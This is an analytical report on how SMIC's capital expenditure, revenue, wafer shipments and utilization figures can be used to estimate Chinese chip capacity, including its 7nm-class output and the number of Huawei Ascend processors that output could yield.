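# SMIC's capital expenditure, revenue and utilization as indicators of Chinese chip capacity

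## What do SMIC's capex, revenue and utilization measure?

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies). It has factories in Shanghai, Beijing, Tianjin and Shenzhen. It ranks second in the world by 2025 sales among companies that do only foundry work, according to SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026).

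Chipmakers build chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that go through hundreds of steps of coating, patterning and etching before being cut into individual chips. SMIC uses wafers 8 and 12 inches across. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers mean more densely packed transistors, though the names no longer match any length on the chip. Mature nodes are 28nm or older, and advanced nodes are 14nm or newer. SMIC makes Huawei's most capable chips using its 7nm process and denser successors, which this report calls "7nm-class".

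Outsiders rely on SMIC's accounts because they have few other sources. SMIC must publish results regularly because its shares trade in Hong Kong and Shanghai, while Huawei has no listed shares and doesn't disclose how many chips it receives. But Ernst & Young audits only the financial statements in SMIC's annual report. Management supplies the capacity and utilization figures, and the quarterly results are unaudited.

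### Counting wafers

Monthly capacity is the number of wafers that SMIC says its factories can process in a month. SMIC states it in 8-inch equivalents, counting each 12-inch wafer as 2.25, the ratio of the two wafer areas, (12/8)². SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) still uses this conversion. In the third quarter of 2026, monthly capacity was 1,116,800, which would be about 496,000 wafers if all were 12-inch.

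The conversion factor doesn't adjust for how hard a wafer is to make. A 7nm-class wafer needs far more processing steps than a 90nm wafer and occupies machines for longer, but if both are 12 inches across, each counts as 2.25 eight-inch wafers. A factory that switched its machines to more complex wafers could therefore lose capacity by this measure while making more valuable chips.

SMIC (2026) defines utilization, in a note to its second-quarter results, as the number of wafers produced in a quarter divided by the company's estimated capacity for that quarter. Utilization reached 97.3% in the third quarter, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026). The measure counts all wafers produced, including those not yet sold. In 2025 SMIC produced 10.13 million wafers and shipped 9.70 million. The rest went into stock, which SMIC attributed to building inventory in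 advance.

The denominator, capacity, is harder to determine. Because it is an estimate, utilization can exceed 100%, as it did in the third quarter of 2021, at 100.3%. Quarterly capacity in this ratio also isn't simply three times monthly capacity. KrASIA's *SMIC posts revenue growth in Q4 as expansion weighs on margins* puts monthly capacity at about 1.06 million wafers at the end of 2025, up roughly 111,000 in a year. Even without that increase, SMIC could have processed about 11.4 million wafers in 2025. Its actual production was 89% of that, but it reported utilization of 93.5%. SMIC must be using a smaller capacity figure to calculate utilization, or counting wafers differently for the two figures. Maintenance shutdowns and machines that arrive late in a quarter might account for the gap, but SMIC does not explain it. Utilization is therefore a fair guide to how busy the factories are,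 but multiplying it by monthly capacity does not give a reliable estimate of production.

New capacity can also lower utilization without any loss of output. Utilization fell five percentage points to 92.1% in the third quarter of 2022, which SMIC (2022) attributed to weaker demand, annual maintenance at one of its factories, and 32,000 wafers a month of added capacity.

Average selling price is wafer revenue divided by wafers shipped, in 8-inch equivalents. For 2025 that is $8,796 million over 9.70 million wafers, or $907 per wafer, equivalent to about $2,040 for a 12-inch wafer. Total revenue was higher, at $9,327 million, because SMIC also sells photomasks (the stencils for patterning a wafer), testing and other services. The average rises when customers pay more for the same wafer or when more expensive wafers make up a larger share of sales. 凤凰网 calculates an average of about $1,008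 for the third quarter of 2026 and warns against reading the increase as higher prices for comparable products.

None of these figures measures how many working chips SMIC makes. SMIC's results don't report yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Low yield can have a small effect on revenue, because some of SMIC's contracts cut the price when yield falls below the agreed level. A wafer with few working chips still counts as one full wafer in utilization.

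### One machine through the accounts

SMIC's capital expenditure (capex) is its spending on land, buildings and equipment, such as etching machines, that will be in use for years.

An equipment order first affects SMIC's capex when the company makes its first payment, which can come well before delivery. In November 2022 SMIC raised its capex plan for the year from $5.0 billion to $6.6 billion, mainly because it had to prepay for equipment with long lead times. It did not say how long those lead times were. Stated capex can therefore rise by about a third before any additional machines reach the factories.

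SMIC records the cost of a machine as construction in progress until the machine is ready for use. This account held $13.2 billion at the end of 2025, up from $12.3 billion a year earlier, and SMIC transferred $7.2 billion out of it during the year as assets came into use. Dividing the average balance by the amount transferred gives a rough waiting time of 21 months. This estimate assumes a steady state, but SMIC is not in one. It also combines slow items, such as buildings, with machines added to existing production lines. The estimate probably includes the wait for delivery too, because no other line on the balance sheet is large enough to contain the prepayments for equipment.

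Depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads a machine's purchase price over its life, starts once the machine is ready for its intended use. SMIC spreads the cost of machinery evenly over 5 to 10 years and that of buildings over 25, so the $50 million machine adds $5 million to $10 million a year to costs (ignoring any resale value), whether or not it processes any wafers. Depreciation and amortisation (the same charge for assets such as licences) made up about 42% of SMIC's cost of sales in the third quarter of 2026, by 凤凰网's calculation. Utilization matters so much to profit because an idle machine costs nearly as much as a busy one. Depreciation can also make profit lag behind an expansion. In the last quarter of 2025, the gross margin narrowed despite high utilization, which KrASIA attributes to the costs that new capacity kept adding.

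Capacity that is ready for use may not yet be in volume production. SMIC describes three stages for a customer's product: a small trial batch, then "risk production", in which engineers raise the yield and expand capacity, then mass production. It doesn't say how long each stage takes, but these stages can delay output. In August 2026, SMIC's management promised to "accelerate the qualification of newly added capacity" to ease shortages.

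Making the wafers then takes more time. In 2025, the unfinished wafers on SMIC's books were worth, on average, nearly ten weeks of its wafer costs. An unfinished wafer carries only part of its final cost, so wafers probably spend longer than that in the factory. SMIC records revenue only when control of the finished wafer passes to the customer. Until then, it records any advance payment as a liability.

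Together, these steps suggest that capex takes roughly two years to show up in revenue, though the lag varies widely. A year's capex and the same year's growth in capacity therefore reflect different machines.

A machine can keep working after its book value reaches zero. In 2025 SMIC charged $3.6 billion of depreciation on machinery that had originally cost about $37 billion. That is a rate of 9.6%, slightly below the lowest rate its policy allows, most likely because much of the equipment is fully depreciated but still on the books. Depreciation is therefore a poor measure of how much old capacity has gone.

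### Two capex figures for one year

SMIC's annual report lists payments of $8,403.5 million for fixed assets, intangible assets and land in 2025, including $8,399.8 million for property, plant and equipment. *SMIC reports 60.7% increase in fourth-quarter profit* (Pan and Kim, 2026) gives the capex that SMIC announced with its quarterly results as $8.1 billion. SMIC publishes no reconciliation of the two figures.

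The notes to the accounts suggest a reason for the gap between stated capex and the cash figure. During 2025 SMIC added $8,097.7 million to construction in progress, which matches stated capex to the nearest $100 million, while its unpaid bills for property, plant and equipment fell by $185 million. Stated capex seems to record what SMIC added during the year, and the cash figure what it paid, including old bills. If so, the gap should reverse when unpaid bills rise, as it did in the first half of 2026.

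| $ million | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated capex | about 8,100 | 3,398.5 |
| Cash paid for property, plant and equipment | 8,399.8 | 2,853.0 |
| Change in unpaid bills | −185 (property, plant and equipment only) | +500 (all trade and other payables) |

The match is not exact, and the 2026 figure for unpaid bills covers more than equipment, but the pattern fits in both directions. Stated capex and cash payments differ little over a full year but can differ a lot in a single quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, stated capex was $1,835.7 million and the cash payment was $1,540.9 million. A data series is therefore consistent only if it uses the same measure throughout.

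Both figures include all the spending of the subsidiaries that SMIC controls, even SMIC South, of which it owns only about two fifths. They exclude the spending of associates, which are companies that SMIC partly owns but does not control. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC paid $1,306 million into associates, more than its stated capex of $1,094 million for that quarter.

### Export controls on SMIC

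Since 2020 the US government has limited what SMIC can buy with its capex. On 18 December 2020 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put SMIC on its Entity List, which means exporters need a licence to send it controlled goods. BIS said it would presume denial of applications for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, including extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced method of printing circuits. It would judge all other applications case by case.

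The word "uniquely" left a large loophole. Most machines in a chip factory can be used for several nodes, and a tool that works at both 28nm and 7nm is not uniquely required for either. SMIC could keep applying to buy such tools for its mature lines, and no one could tell from the purchase or the resulting capex where the tools ended up.

The rules that BIS issued on 7 October 2022 applied to factories rather than to a particular company. They required licences for equipment bound for any plant in China that makes advanced chips, and for logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) they set the threshold at 16/14nm instead of the earlier 10nm. They also restricted the help that American citizens and companies could give such plants. A month later SMIC said that, on a preliminary reading, the rules would hurt its production and operations. It forecast that revenue would fall by 13% to 15%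 for the quarter, partly because some customers needed time to interpret the rules. The same announcement included the larger capex plan, with its prepayments for equipment, but SMIC did not link the plan to the rules, and the timing alone does not prove a link.

BIS widened the range of controlled equipment in October 2023. In December 2024 it targeted equipment made outside the United States by adding a new label, "Footnote 5", to certain companies on the Entity List, including some SMIC affiliates. Suppliers need a licence to send these companies specified foreign-made equipment that depends on American technology or contains American chips. BIS exempted exports from a group of allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls and are home to several of the most important toolmakers.

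In March 2026, SMIC still included both listings among the risks it described to shareholders. It warned that a stricter licence policy could restrict its supply of equipment, raw materials, parts, software and servicing. If SMIC is refused a machine, its capex is delayed or diverted. A missing spare part instead idles a machine that SMIC has already paid for, so any effect on the published figures would appear in utilization.

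### Silence about nodes

The controls depend on process node, but SMIC no longer breaks down its figures by node. Its quarterly releases used to divide wafer revenue this way, although by 2021 they had merged 28nm and everything newer into a single line. By the third quarter of 2022, SMIC had dropped the breakdown. Its release for that quarter splits revenue by geography, service type, application and wafer size, as do the 2026 releases. SMIC reports capex, monthly capacity and utilization only for the company as a whole.

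Even SMIC's standard company description has become vaguer. The 2022 version listed technologies from "0.35 micron to FinFET" (the fin-shaped transistor SMIC uses at 14nm and below) and gave the number of factories in operation and under construction. The 2026 version mentions 8-inch and 12-inch wafers but leaves out the nodes and the number of factories.

SMIC is no more open about its research. It spent $774 million on research and development in 2025, but its annual report for that year lists seven continuing development projects, none newer than 28nm. Two are at 28nm, one for chips that leak little power and one for chips with built-in flash memory. The other five cover radio, power-management, automotive and display-driver chips on older processes.

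## How have the figures moved since 2020, and how much capacity did the money buy?

SMIC doubled its monthly capacity between the end of 2020 and the end of 2025, and its stated capex over those five years was about $34 billion. From 2020 to 2025, annual revenue grew 2.4-fold, despite one sharp fall, and depreciation nearly tripled.

| Year | Revenue ($ billion) | Stated capex ($ billion) | Cash paid for fixed assets ($ billion) | Monthly capacity at end of period (thousand) | Utilization | Wafers shipped (million) | Gross margin | Depreciation and amortisation ($ billion) |
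|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.91 | 5.7 | – | 521 | about 98% | 5.7 | 23.6% | 1.3 |
| 2021 | 5.44 | 4.5 | 4.12 | 621 | about 100% | 6.75 | 30.8% | 1.87 |
| 2022 | 7.27 | 6.35 | 6.17 | 714 | about 92% | 7.10 | 38.0% | 2.27 |
| 2023 | 6.32 | 7.47 | 7.63 | 806 | about 75% | 5.87 | 19.3% | 2.67 |
| 2024 | 8.03 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 948 | about 85.5% | 8.02 | 18.0% | 3.22 |
| 2025 | 9.33 | 8.1 | 8.40 | 1,059 | 93.5% | 9.70 | 21.0% | 3.81 |
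| January–September 2026 | 8.70 | 4.49 | 2.85 (to June) | 1,117 | about 95% | 8.41 | 25.5% | 3.57 |

Capacity and shipments are in 8-inch wafer equivalents. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods sold. Revenue, cash payments, shipments, margin and depreciation for 2021 to 2025 come from the five-year table in SMIC's 2025 annual report, so the cash series starts in 2021. The 2020 figures, stated capex and year-end capacity come from SMIC's fourth-quarter announcements. Utilization for 2020, 2021 and 2026 is a simple average of the quarterly figures.

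SMIC's capex was $7 billion to $7.5 billion in each of 2023 and 2024, the range commentators often give for its annual spending. SMIC spent less in each of the three years before that, and more in 2025.

SMIC paid $34.0 billion for fixed assets from 2021 to 2025, while its operations generated only $18.1 billion of cash. Its borrowings rose from $5.7 billion at the end of 2021 to $12.6 billion at the end of 2025, and outside investors put capital into its subsidiaries. Those investors added another $1.8 billion in the first half of 2026. With this outside funding, capex can keep rising while sales fall, as it did in 2023.

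### The 2022 peak and the slump

SMIC's revenue rose 34% in 2022, but it shipped only 5% more wafers. Most of the growth therefore came from higher prices and more expensive products, toward the end of a worldwide chip shortage. Gross margin reached 38%, higher than in any year since.

The market weakened in the second half of 2022. TechInsights' *SMIC Reports 2022 Third Quarter Results* includes a management comment about falling demand. In mid-2024, Reuters was still writing of "signs of recovery" from a slump that began in late 2022.

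In 2023 SMIC shipped 17% fewer wafers and ran its factories at about three quarters of capacity. Revenue fell $950 million while depreciation and amortisation rose $400 million, and gross margin halved. Yet cash paid for fixed assets rose 24%, and monthly capacity grew by about 92,000 wafers.

Much of the equipment SMIC bought during the slump was probably already on order, given the prepayments it made in late 2022. The timing also suggests that SMIC feared the next export rule would put some tools out of reach, which would make it worth buying machines early even if they sat idle and would cost less later. Either way, capex was a poor guide to demand in 2023, when spending rose even though order books were not full.

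### Recovery through volume

Utilization recovered in 2024, reaching 85.2% in the second quarter, according to Gizmochina's *SMIC is seeing a significant year on year increase in its revenue* (2024), and 90.4% in the third, when quarterly revenue passed $2 billion for the first time, according to DIGITIMES. SMIC shipped 37% more wafers in 2024 than in 2023. Gross margin still fell to 18.0%, lower than during the slump, because each wafer brought in less revenue and the machines bought in those years had started to depreciate.

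The pattern continued in 2025, when shipments rose by 21% and the average selling price fell from $933 to $907. Utilization rose by eight percentage points, enough to lift the margin to 21.0% despite an extra $590 million of depreciation and amortisation. Unlike the 2022 peak, the record revenue of 2025 came from selling more wafers at lower prices.

### Demand in 2026

Prices have since risen. Revenue grew from $2.51 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $3.01 billion in the second and $3.19 billion in the third, 34% more than in the third quarter of 2025. Gross margin rose from 20.1% to 25.3% to 29.9% over the same three quarters.

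In the August earnings call, transcribed in Dolphin Research's *SMIC (Trans)* (2026), management said SMIC began negotiating price increases around February, customer by customer, for the processes in shortest supply. It left prices for smartphone and display-driver chips unchanged. SMIC sets the price when a wafer enters production, so many of the wafers shipped in the second quarter still carried old prices. Shipments rose by 14.4% that quarter, and the average selling price rose by 5.7%.

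Management attributes the demand mostly to artificial intelligence, though not mainly to AI processors. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that customers wanted more BCD chips, specialty memory and controller chips than SMIC had expected (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). BCD chips combine analogue, digital and high-voltage transistors and are used mainly to regulate power. Management calls such products "supporting chips". It estimates that a rack of 72 AI processors, with its peripherals, can need more than 16,000 power components.

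AI also affects SMIC indirectly. Management said on the August call that foreign memory makers were moving capacity to AI products and leaving specialty memory, including NOR flash (a type that holds a device's start-up code), to others. Chinese customers were also moving orders from foreign foundries to domestic ones.

Most of this is mature-node work. SMIC develops its BCD processes at 90nm and on 8-inch wafers, and management said 40nm and 28nm benefit from the boom only gradually. Management also mentioned strong demand for advanced computing chips but gave no figure.

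SMIC's revenue categories do not show how large the AI effect is. The company has historically counted supporting chips under industrial products or edge computing, so growth in "industrial and automotive" may not come from cars. That category and "computer and tablet" each grew by 26% from the second quarter to the third, according to IT之家's *中芯国际赵海军：智能手机和消费电子需求仍较为疲弱，本土化切换带动三领域增长* (2026). Smartphone revenue fell by 8% and consumer electronics revenue by 1%. Smartphones now account for 14.3% of wafer revenue, down from 21.5% a year earlier.

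Some of the demand may come from customers ordering chips earlier than they need them. Management acknowledged in August that customers feared shortages and higher prices in 2027 and were building inventory to secure capacity. Zhao expects capacity to stay very tight until the middle or second half of 2028, which he described as the industry's consensus. If customers are ordering more than they need because they share that view, orders could drop quickly once it changes. In August, smartphone customers were already using up chips they had bought earlier.

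SMIC forecasts fourth-quarter revenue growth of 4% to 6% and a gross margin of 26% to 28%. That would put 2026 revenue above $12 billion, nearly 30% more than in 2025. Management expects depreciation to grow at about the same rate, to nearly $5.0 billion. Under SMIC's earlier plans, depreciation would have peaked in 2027. The company has been adding equipment to those plans since customers raised their AI orders, and it no longer gives a firm date for the peak.

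### What pushed utilization to 97.3%

The third-quarter utilization figure needs some care. 第一财经's *AI拉动中芯、华虹业绩，四季度量价齐升趋势有望延续* (2026), a Chinese business news report on the November call, cites Zhao's explanation that rush orders led SMIC to start fewer engineering and research wafers, which raised utilization by 3.6 points.

In August, SMIC's management said it would hold utilization at around 95% to keep about 5% of capacity for research and development. Research wafers therefore seem to use capacity but count only partly, if at all, as output. If so, 95% is close to the normal ceiling, and utilization above that means SMIC has postponed some development work. SMIC plans to start more research wafers in the fourth quarter and expects utilization to slip a little, even as revenue grows.

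### Late tools and low capex

SMIC guided for 2026 capex roughly flat with 2025's $8.1 billion. It stated capex of $1.563 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $1.836 billion in the second and $1.094 billion in the third, a total of about $4.5 billion. Dolphin Research put the same three quarters of 2025 at $5.7 billion. To meet its guidance, SMIC would have to spend about $3.6 billion in the fourth quarter, about 50% more than in the fourth quarter of 2025.

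Zhao blamed the global equipment market. Toolmakers are taking longer to deliver, and some delivery dates remain uncertain. He said this might disrupt full-year capex but would not affect the expansion planned for 2026.

Both halves of that statement can be true, because the capacity SMIC adds this year comes from earlier purchases. On the August call, management said it typically takes about 16 months from building a line to customer approval of the products made on it. Monthly capacity rose by about 20,000 wafers in the third quarter, slightly more than in the second, even though capex fell by 40%. If tools keep arriving late, the effect on capacity should show in 2027 or later, during the shortage Zhao predicts.

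His explanation is plausible, since chipmakers everywhere are expanding, but the capex figure can't confirm it. SMIC's accounts don't distinguish equipment delayed by busy suppliers from equipment delayed by export licensing.

### The price of added capacity

From the end of 2020 to the end of 2025, SMIC added about 538,000 wafers of monthly capacity. Dividing by 2.25 gives about 239,000 12-inch wafers. Stated capex for 2021 to 2025 adds up to $33.75 billion, so:

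$33.75 billion ÷ 239,000 ≈ $141,000 for each 12-inch wafer of monthly capacity.

Using cash payments instead gives $142,000. Starting and ending the capex series a year earlier, to allow for the lag between spending and capacity, gives $131,000. That lag makes single-year calculations close to useless, with results ranging from about $100,000 in 2021 to more than $180,000 in 2023.

SMIC's own project announcements provide a benchmark. Between 2020 and 2022 it announced four large 12-inch projects for processes at 28nm and older.

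| Project | Announced | Budget ($ billion) | Planned monthly capacity (12-inch wafers) | Budget per wafer of monthly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 2020 | 7.6 | 100,000 | $76,000 |
| Shenzhen | 2021 | 2.35 | 40,000 | $59,000 |
| Shanghai Lingang | 2021 | 8.87 | 100,000 | $89,000 |
| Tianjin | 2022 | 7.5 | 100,000 | $75,000 |
| All four | | 26.3 | 340,000 | $77,000 |

SMIC has spent almost twice as much per unit of added capacity as it budgeted for mature-node factories. At the budgeted rate, the 239,000 wafers of added capacity would have cost $18.5 billion, about $15 billion less than SMIC spent.

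Unfinished projects could account for a large part of the excess. Subtracting the $13.2 billion that SMIC still held as construction in progress at the end of 2025 lowers the cost to about $86,000 per wafer and the excess to about $2 billion. This subtracts too much, because the total leaves out what SMIC had already spent on assets that were under construction when the period began and came into use after 2020. If the budgets are a fair benchmark, the true excess is between $2 billion and $15 billion.

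They may not be. SMIC drew them up before the export rules of October 2022, and equipment may have cost more than it planned, or it may have bought tools and spares earlier than it needed them. Several other kinds of spending would also raise the average:

- replacing worn-out machines, which costs money but adds no capacity
- equipment for research, photomasks and other services
- buildings large enough for production lines that SMIC has yet to install
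- advanced-node lines, which need more machines for each wafer they process.

The last item matters most to anyone studying export controls, but the calculation doesn't show how much of the excess went to it. SMIC says only that most of its 2025 capex went on expanding capacity, and it gives no amount for any of these other uses. Replacement spending alone could be large, because SMIC entered 2021 with half a million wafers of monthly capacity already running.

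### Does reported utilization match shipments?

Shipments are a rough check on utilization. If the factories are almost full, SMIC's quarterly wafer shipments should be close to three times its monthly capacity. *China's Top Contract Chipmaker Sees Strong Q3 Growth, Profits* provides the 2025 figures below, and 凤凰网 provides the 2026 figures.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
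| Wafers shipped | 2.50 million | 3.03 million |
| Monthly capacity × 3 | 3.06 million | 3.35 million |
| Shipments as a share of capacity | 82% | 91% |
| Reported utilization | 95.8% | 97.3% |
| Gap | 14 points | 7 points |

New capacity explains little of the gap. SMIC's monthly capacity figure is probably for the end of the quarter, when some machines have only just started, but using the average of the opening and closing figures narrows the gap by only about one percentage point. Research wafers don't explain the gap either if they count towards capacity but not output, because they would lower both percentages in the same way.

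Wafers that SMIC made but did not ship are a better explanation, but at most a partial one. If utilization were measured against three times monthly capacity, a rate of 95.8% in the third quarter of 2025 would mean that SMIC made about 430,000 more wafers than it shipped. The second quarter would add another 350,000. But SMIC reports that production exceeded shipments by only 430,000 in the whole of 2025.

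Much of the rest probably arises because SMIC seems to calculate utilization from a smaller capacity figure, which may exclude lines still in the 16-month qualification period.

The gap also varies too much to be only a matter of definition. It was about one point in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 15 points in the first quarter of 2026, when SMIC shipped 2.51 million wafers against 3.23 million of capacity. It then fell by more than half in one quarter. In August, management attributed the drop to urgent customer demand, which led SMIC to speed up the wafers nearest to completion and slow some new ones.

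SMIC's shipments rose by 21% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Capacity grew by about 9% and higher utilization added less than 2%, which together account for about half of the increase. The other half came from shipping more wafers relative to reported output, and SMIC can't keep raising that ratio. In August, management warned that it had little room left to bring deliveries forward and that further growth in volume would depend on steadily adding new lines.

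## How much of SMIC's capacity is 7nm-class?

SMIC publishes no figure for its 7nm-class production. It doesn't describe any of its factories as "advanced", according to Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output to meet AI demand*. Outside estimates for around the end of 2025 range from under 20,000 to about 50,000 12-inch wafers a month, or 4% to 11% of SMIC's total capacity.

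### What outsiders estimate

Writing for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call these figures conservative.

In February 2026, Nikkei Asia reported a much lower figure from two sources, who said that China as a whole produced fewer than 20,000 wafers of "relatively advanced" chips and was aiming for 100,000 within one to two years. The article doesn't specify the period these wafer counts cover. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* treats them as monthly, the only interpretation that makes sense for an industry of this size.

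Citing "industry discussions", the investment bank UBS told clients that the combined "capacity expansion" of several advanced factories could reach 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month or more in 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025, and that China was aiming for 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027. Tom's Hardware, which quotes the bank, takes the 2025 figure as existing capacity at 28nm and below. The figure seems more likely to be the capacity added that year, because three years of additions at these rates would total 130,000 to 170,000 wafers a month, close to the 2027 target.

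The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026. TrendForce's *SMIC 1H25 Net Profit Rises 35.6%* (2025), which relays the report, gives no figure for the capacity to be doubled.

The table converts the estimates to SMIC's unit. The last column compares them with SMIC's total monthly capacity of 1,058,750 at the end of 2025.

| Estimate | Covers | 12-inch wafers a month | 8-inch equivalents | Share of SMIC's end-2025 total |
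|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, end of 2025 | SMIC, 7nm and below | 45,000 | 101,000 | 9.6% |
| Patel and colleagues, 2026 | SMIC, 7nm and below | 60,000 | 135,000 | 12.8% |
| Nikkei Asia, February 2026 | All of China, "relatively advanced" | under 20,000 | under 45,000 | under 4.3% |
| Nikkei Asia, target for 2027 or 2028 | All of China, "relatively advanced" | 100,000 | 225,000 | – |

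### Why the estimates differ

Counting all of China's capacity rather than just SMIC's explains little of the present gap. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has only just begun 7nm production and may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Almost all the wafers that Nikkei's sources counted must therefore have come from SMIC. The distinction matters more for the targets, which depend on several companies.

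Inconsistent node names also make this capacity hard to count. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which SMIC makes on its newest process, N+3. They class N+3 as a third-generation 7nm process and found it about as dense as N6, a refined 7nm process from the leading foundry, Taiwan's TSMC. Nikkei describes N+3 as an attempt to match 5nm performance. Analysts may therefore count the same wafer as either 7nm or 5nm, and a count of "advanced" wafers may also include 14nm or even 28nm.

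The largest difference is probably that Patel and colleagues estimate how much SMIC's lines could process, while Nikkei's sources spoke of how much China produces. Output can be lower than capacity if a line lacks a machine. Tom's Hardware quotes Zhao Haijun as saying that SMIC had bought some key equipment early but might not yet have the supporting equipment, so the early purchases might not form production lines in 2026. He didn't say which nodes the equipment was for.

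SMIC's utilization limits how much this explanation can account for. If SMIC had capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month and made 20,000, 25,000 would be idle, or about 56,000 in 8-inch equivalents. At 93.5% utilization in 2025, the whole company had only about 69,000 to spare, so its mature lines would have been almost full. By the third quarter of 2026, utilization was 97.3% and spare capacity had fallen to about 30,000. Idle capacity of 56,000 would then be possible only if SMIC excluded unfinished or unqualified lines when calculating utilization, as its figures suggest it does.

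### Would a doubling show in the totals?

Zhao said SMIC planned to add about 40,000 12-inch wafers of monthly capacity in 2026, equivalent to 90,000 8-inch wafers. Doubling advanced capacity from 20,000 wafers a month would take half of that addition, but doubling it from 45,000 would take more than SMIC planned to add, so it would also have to convert existing lines.

SMIC's total capacity rose by about 58,000 8-inch equivalents in the first nine months of 2026, or 26,000 12-inch wafers. According to AnySilicon, SMIC's management said the company added about 8,000 12-inch wafers of capacity in the second quarter, nearly all of that quarter's growth. But SMIC uses 12-inch wafers for 40nm and 28nm chips as well as for 7nm, so the additions could include 20,000 advanced wafers or none.

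Converting mature lines to 7nm-class production would be even harder to see. Patel and colleagues point out that the NXT:1980, a lithography machine that Dutch manufacturer ASML can still sell to some SMIC factories, can do 7nm-class work, though this takes more steps. For the fins of its N+3 transistors, SMIC appears to print lines 128nm apart and then divide the spacing by four with repeated deposition and etching. Suppose a 7nm-class wafer needs twice the machine time of a mature one. Converting enough lines for another 20,000 advanced wafers would then remove 40,000 mature wafers, and SMIC's reported capacity would fall by about 4% while its advanced capacity doubled. A year's normal expansion would be enough to hide that fall.

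### From wafers to Ascend processors

Huawei's Ascend processors, which it sells for AI computing, show why a wafer count says little about the number of chips. Each wafer holds many dies, the separate pieces of silicon that become chips. The research group Epoch AI, in its analysis of Huawei's roadmap, gives the Ascend 910C two dies of about 665 mm² each and its successor, the Ascend 950, two of about 400 mm². A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is:

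dies = πr²/A − 2πr/√(2A)

Here r is the wafer's radius, 150mm, and A is the area of a die. The second term allows for dies lost at the edge. The formula gives about 80 dies per wafer for the 910C and 143 for the 950.

Defects then ruin some of the dies. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of dies of area A without a defect is e^(−D × A), so yield drops quickly as dies grow. Epoch AI considers a case where Huawei's 137 mm² Kirin 9020 phone processor has a yield of 70%. The same defect density would give an 800 mm² die a yield of only 12%. The 70% is an assumption, and Patel and colleagues say only that SMIC's 7nm-class yields are poor.

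The table applies the formula to 10,000 wafers a month for a year, at the yield Epoch AI uses, a lower one and a higher one.

| Yield of the phone chip | Yield of a 910C die | 910C processors a year | Yield of a 950 die | 950 processors a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5% | 0.17 million | 13% | 1.1 million |
| 70% | 18% | 0.85 million | 35% | 3.0 million |
| 85% | 45% | 2.2 million | 62% | 5.3 million |

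The number of 910Cs from the same wafers varies thirteenfold. These figures leave out packaging losses, which Epoch AI assumes affect a fifth of 910Cs. They also don't count faulty dies that Huawei could still use by switching off the defective sections. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei probably made the 950's dies smaller to reduce its losses, because it could no longer count on dies from TSMC.

Working backwards from shipments is no more precise. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, a number limited by memory supply. With the same packaging loss, making them would take 2,500 wafers a month at the highest yield, 4,400 at the middle yield and 11,800 at the lowest. All three are below even Nikkei's figure, leaving wafers for phone processors and other companies' chips.

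The formula also casts doubt on the claim by Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. That many wafers have room for only 1.6 million 910C dies, even if every die works. They have room for 2.9 million of the 950's dies, but getting two million working ones would take a 70% yield on a large die. Patel and colleagues may have meant a longer period.

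### What SMIC's revenue allows

Multiplying wafers by price gives a separate check, but SMIC's 7nm price is not public. The nearest substitute is an estimate from Huawei's purchases at TSMC. Epoch AI says Huawei used another company, Sophgo, to buy roughly $500 million of 7nm wafers in 2024, in breach of export controls. Patel and colleagues say Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. If both figures describe the same purchase, each die cost about $172, and a wafer with 80 dies cost about $13,800. If the 2.9 million includes only working dies, a yield slightly above 70% would put the wafer price at about $10,000.

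The calculation below uses the lower figure, $10,000, which makes a high wafer count easier to reconcile with SMIC's revenue. The final column divides SMIC's remaining 2025 wafer revenue by its remaining shipments.

| 7nm-class wafers sold a month, 2025 average | Revenue at $10,000 each | Share of wafer revenue | Average price left for all other wafers (8-inch equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1.2 billion | 14% | $806 |
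| 20,000 | $2.4 billion | 27% | $698 |
| 30,000 | $3.6 billion | 41% | $585 |
| 45,000 | $5.4 billion | 61% | $400 |

In 2020, two years before SemiAnalysis first reported that SMIC was shipping 7nm chips, SMIC's revenue, including services, was about $690 per wafer shipped. An average of $400 for mature wafers in 2025 is hard to believe, even though prices have fallen in recent years.

SMIC's revenue from mature chips also suggests that it sold fewer than 45,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. Its 8-inch wafers, all of them mature, brought in $2.0 billion that year. SMIC North, a Beijing subsidiary that mainly works at 28nm to 65nm, had revenue of 9.0 billion yuan in the first eight months, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Announced Two Massive Capital Investment* (2026). At that rate it would have earned about $1.9 billion over the full year. Subtracting both from SMIC's wafer revenue leaves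 $4.9 billion for its advanced wafers and its other mature 12-inch factories combined. At 45,000 a month, the advanced wafers alone would have earned $5.4 billion.

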